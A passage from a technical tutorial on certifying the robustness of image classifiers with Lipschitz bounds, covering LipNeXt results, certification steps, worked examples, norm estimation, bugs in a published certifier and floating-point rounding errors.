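The highest certified accuracies among these networks belong to LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained with EMMA and not with logit annealing.

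| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not reported |

To certify images at the much larger radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network with a larger target radius. It certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

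Part of the improvement comes from the architecture. At 36/255, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters leads BRONets of similar size by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 5.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. All of these models use EMMA without annealing or generated images. The Tiny-ImageNet lead is more than twice the 2.1 points that BRONet gained there from logit annealing.

Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters also raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 to 3.0 points on the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, it lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. Trained with generated images, the larger network reached 54.9% at that radius.

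LipNeXt's ablations vary the architecture and the optimizer but not the loss, so it is unknown whether logit annealing would improve a network of this size. An experiment could answer this without a new method, because BRONet already combines EMMA with logit annealing. The latest margin loss in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial is logit annealing, from 2025. Chiron and colleagues' 2026 method, LiST, keeps the offset loss.

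## Certifying the trained network and checking the certificate

The final certificate depends only on the trained network, a valid Lipschitz bound for it and the logits it gives each test image, not on the training loss. Certification takes five steps.

1. Freeze the weights and the batch-normalization statistics, so that the network uses its running averages.
2. Compute every layer's norm again, this time to convergence, and combine the norms into L or the pairwise bounds K_yi. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this once for the whole network.
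3. Run each test image through the network and keep its logits as they are, with no added margin. For a network trained with the GloRo loss, drop the extra class ⊥.
4. Compute the certified radius of the predicted class. The basic certificate divides the logit margin by √2 · L. The pairwise certificate divides the lead over each other class by that pair's bound and takes the smallest result.
5. Report the share of images that the network classifies correctly, and the share that it classifies correctly with a radius of at least 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

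If training divided the logits by a temperature, the logits and L must both include that division or both leave it out. Lai and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the radius. Each network's curve starts at its clean accuracy, and comparing the curves shows where one network overtakes another, which can't be seen from certified accuracy at a single radius.

### Five examples

Suppose a network with three classes has L = 1.5, so the basic certificate divides every margin by 2.121. Its pairwise bounds are 1.6 for the cat-dog pair and 2.0 for each of the other two pairs.

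| Image | True class | Logits for cat, dog, ship | Prediction | Basic radius | Pairwise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 | Cat | 0.377 | 0.500 |
| B | Dog | 0.4, 1.5, 0.2 | Dog | 0.519 | 0.650 |
| C | Ship | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | Ship | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| D | Cat | 0.2, 1.6, 0.1 | Dog | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| E | Ship | 0.1, 0.6, 1.0 | Ship | 0.189 | 0.200 |

The network classifies four of the five images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. With the basic certificate, its certified accuracy is 60% at 36/255 (images A, B and E), 40% at 72/255 (A and B) and 20% at 108/255 (B alone). The pairwise certificate raises certified accuracy at 108/255 to 40%, because it increases A's radius to more than 0.424.

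Image D has the largest radius in the table, but its prediction is wrong. It counts towards the share of predictions with a certificate, which is 80% at 36/255, but not towards certified accuracy. These two shares can differ widely on real data. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports a CIFAR-10 network with certificates for 46.1% of its test predictions at a radius of 0.141 but a certified accuracy of 36.0%, so about one test image in ten had a certificate for the wrong label.

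### Where training and certification differ

| In training | In certification | Is the certificate valid? | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of power iteration per step | Converged norms | Yes, unless L comes from the training estimate | The loss asks for too small a margin when the estimate is low |
| Logits from batch statistics, L from running averages | Running averages for both | Yes, if the deployed network uses them too | The loss combines the logits of one function with the bound of another |
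| Basic certificate | Pairwise certificate | Yes, and its radii are at least as large | The loss asks for more margin than some pairs need |

None of these differences invalidates the certificate if the five steps are followed, but careless code can turn the first two into errors. If the network is left in training mode, batch normalization rescales each image using statistics that depend on the other images in the batch. The network then computes a different function from the one for which L was computed, and its prediction for an image can change even when the image does not.

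In the example above, the basic certificate requires a third more margin between cat and dog than the pairwise certificate. One can also train a network with pairwise bounds and certify it with the basic certificate, which is valid but gives smaller radii.

### Why power iteration errs on the unsafe side

Power iteration estimates the norm of W as ‖Wu‖, where u has length 1. The true norm is the maximum of ‖Wu‖ over all such u, so the estimate can never exceed it. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the certified radii too large. In the earlier three-layer example, the product of the first estimates is 2.25 instead of 4.5, which would double every radius.

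Even after the estimate seems to stop changing, it can be well below the true norm. Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 1, and u starts close to (0.001, 1). The first three estimates are all 1.000 to three decimal places. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would return about half the true norm, although a few more rounds would bring the estimate close to 2. If u starts exactly at right angles to the direction that W stretches most, the estimate may never reach the true norm.

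#### A correction that holds with high probability

Tsuzuku and colleagues give a way to turn the estimate into an upper bound. Let R_k be the length of WᵀWu in round k, which approaches ‖W‖² from below. Let n be the number of inputs to the layer, and let

Δ_k = n · (R_k − R_{k−1})

If u starts as a vector of random Gaussian numbers, then with probability greater than 1 − √(2/π)

‖W‖² ≤ R_k + ½ · (Δ_k + √(Δ_k · (4R_k + Δ_k)))

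That probability is only about 20%, so a single start gives a very weak guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore suggest using 128 random starts and taking the largest resulting bound, which lowers the failure probability below 10⁻¹².

The correction shrinks as the estimate converges. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and R_k = 4, a last change of 0.0001 raises the bound on the norm from 2 to 2.30, while a last change of 0.000001 raises it only to 2.03.

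The vector u left over from training can't be used here, because the theorem assumes a fresh random start. The method also makes the certificate probabilistic. The randomness comes from the starting vectors rather than the images, so one failure could make L too small for the whole test set.

#### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. They start with G = W and repeatedly replace G by GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After k rounds, they take the Frobenius norm of G, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and undo the squaring:

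‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_k‖_F^(1/2^k)

The inequality holds after every round because the Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the largest singular value. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound soon becomes tight. For the matrix that multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 1, the two methods give the following values if power iteration starts with equal entries.

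| | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| Second value | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| Third value | 1.997 | 2.001 |
| Fourth value | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal, but even with 512 equal singular values, it is less than 0.1% too high after 12 rounds. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration matched the reference value to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

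The entries of G can grow very large, so the program has to rescale G in each round and undo the rescaling at the end. If it skips this last step, the result is no longer an upper bound.

Gram iteration also requires writing out the matrix, which is impractical for a large convolution. Delattre and colleagues use the Fourier transform to split the convolution into many small matrices, but this split is exact only for circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges. Most networks pad with zeros instead, and the norm for circular padding can then be too low. For a row of three pixels and a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, the norm is √3, or about 1.732, with circular padding but about 1.802 with zero padding. Computing the circular norm on a slightly larger grid gives a valid bound for the zero-padded filter, because the added zeros keep the two edges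 apart. In this example, one extra position gives a bound of 2.

### Errors in a published certifier

A bug in the program that certifies predictions can produce wrong certificates even when the underlying theorem is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo and found three ways to make it certify fragile predictions.

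The first is a bug in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides each vector v by ‖v‖ + 10⁻⁹ instead of ‖v‖. If a layer's weights are very small, ‖v‖ can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector has length much less than 1 and the estimated norm is too low.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last layer. These changes cancel in the product of the norms, so L should have stayed about the same, but the code's estimate collapsed. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the network's true robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images was at most 13.2%.

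Someone could use this bug to publish a fragile network that appears certified. Tobler and colleagues add that an attacker who chooses only the initial weights can cause the same error, even if the victim then trains the network with the GloRo loss.

The second error is that, when finding the strongest rival, the code excludes every class tied for the largest logit instead of only the predicted class. If all the logits are equal, no rival remains and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

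The third problem comes from rounding. When the weights are close to the smallest numbers the format can hold, the code computes a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero and certifies everything.

#### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. Their program computes the layer norms by Gram iteration and applies the pairwise certificate with a strict inequality, so it never certifies a tie. It calculates with exact fractions, and whenever it rounds a number, it adds the possible error to the bound.

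These precautions barely lower certified accuracy on networks that nobody has tampered with. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, the verified program certified 95.74% of the predictions, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. Several attacks failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so at most 1.72% of the test images can be robust without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 35.95%, which was 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo figure.

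The main drawback was the time needed to compute the bounds, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took only about 8 milliseconds to certify. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Tobler and colleagues consider the original GloRo code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for certification.

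### Rounding in the network itself

The verified program proves a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Murray points out that a network with rounding is not Lipschitz for any constant L, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

Certificates usually have some slack, which might be enough to absorb the rounding. To check, Murray searched for false certificates from the verified program, using the networks on which Tobler and colleagues had tested it. In float32, the usual 32-bit number format, the search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In the 16-bit format float16, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found none for these networks in float32.

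The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the network behaves almost as before. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.06 apart, so the large values cause rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

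#### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray's remedy is to require a slightly larger lead over each other class:

z_y(x) − z_i(x) > K_yi · r + E_x + E_r

E_x bounds the rounding error in this lead at the image itself, and E_r bounds it at any input within distance r. Both are needed because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the proof has to go from rounded to exact logits at the image, then from exact back to rounded logits at the other input. Murray's program also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

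The table shows certified accuracy in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and measured how far the float32 values deviated, which gives tighter limits on the error.

| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Tighter error limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
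| EMNIST-ByClass (62 handwritten characters) | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the other datasets. The limits on rounding error grow with the length of the input vector, while the lead the ordinary certificate requires grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the test radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers.

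In float64, accounting for rounding error removed no certificates. Running the trained network in float64 is therefore the simplest solution if the extra computation is acceptable. In float16, the error bounds were so large that Murray's program certified nothing.

#### Networks trained in low precision

This matters for recent large networks such as LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained in bfloat16. That format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, compared with 11 for float16 and 24 for float32. Murray's theory assumes that a network adds up its products in the same format as its weights, so it does not yet cover the many processors that add up 16-bit products in 32 bits, which is more accurate.

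Training in low precision does not itself invalidate a certificate, because the weights can be converted to float32 or float64 without further loss and the network can then be certified and deployed in that format. But the layer norms must be recomputed for the converted weights. Rounding the entries of an orthogonal matrix can push its norm slightly above 1, and an excess of 1% in each of 32 layers would make the network's assumed bound of 1 about 27% too low. LipNeXt's approximate updates also let the weight matrices drift away from orthogonality between resets, so certification should use the matrices as they are after a reset.

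### Trying to refute a certificate

An attack within the certified radius tests the whole calculation at once, including the code, the units and the number format.

1. Choose test images with a certificate, whether or not their predictions are correct, and note each certified radius r.
2. Search for a perturbation shorter than r that changes the predicted class. Use a gradient attack with many random starts, and attack the network exactly as it will be deployed.
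3. If the attack succeeds, recompute the length of the perturbation in high precision and in the units of the certificate, then run both images through the network again.
4. If the perturbation is still shorter than r and the prediction still changes, the certificate is false.

One confirmed successful attack within the certified radius refutes the certificate and casts doubt on every other certificate that relies on the same L. The cause may be a norm estimate that had not converged, a network left in training mode, the wrong padding, or a radius measured after preprocessing.

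An attack that finds no adversarial perturbation within the certified radius does not prove the certificate correct, and even a perfect attack could miss a serious error in the Lipschitz bound L. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' small margin-trained network, the shortest perturbation that the attack found was typically 1.72 times as long as the certified radius. If L had been 40% too low, the radii would have been 1.67 times as large, and the perturbation found for a typical image would still have been outside its radius. The attack should therefore focus on images whose certified radius is closest to the length of the shortest known adversarial perturbation.

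Tests with known answers can catch errors that attacks miss. Gram iteration should never give a lower value for a layer than power iteration does, apart from rounding. In a ReLU network without biases, halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every certified radius unchanged. Repeated enough times, this test would have exposed the power-iteration bug in the GloRo code. An input with tied top logits should get a radius of zero, and checking this would have exposed the error in how that code chooses rival classes.
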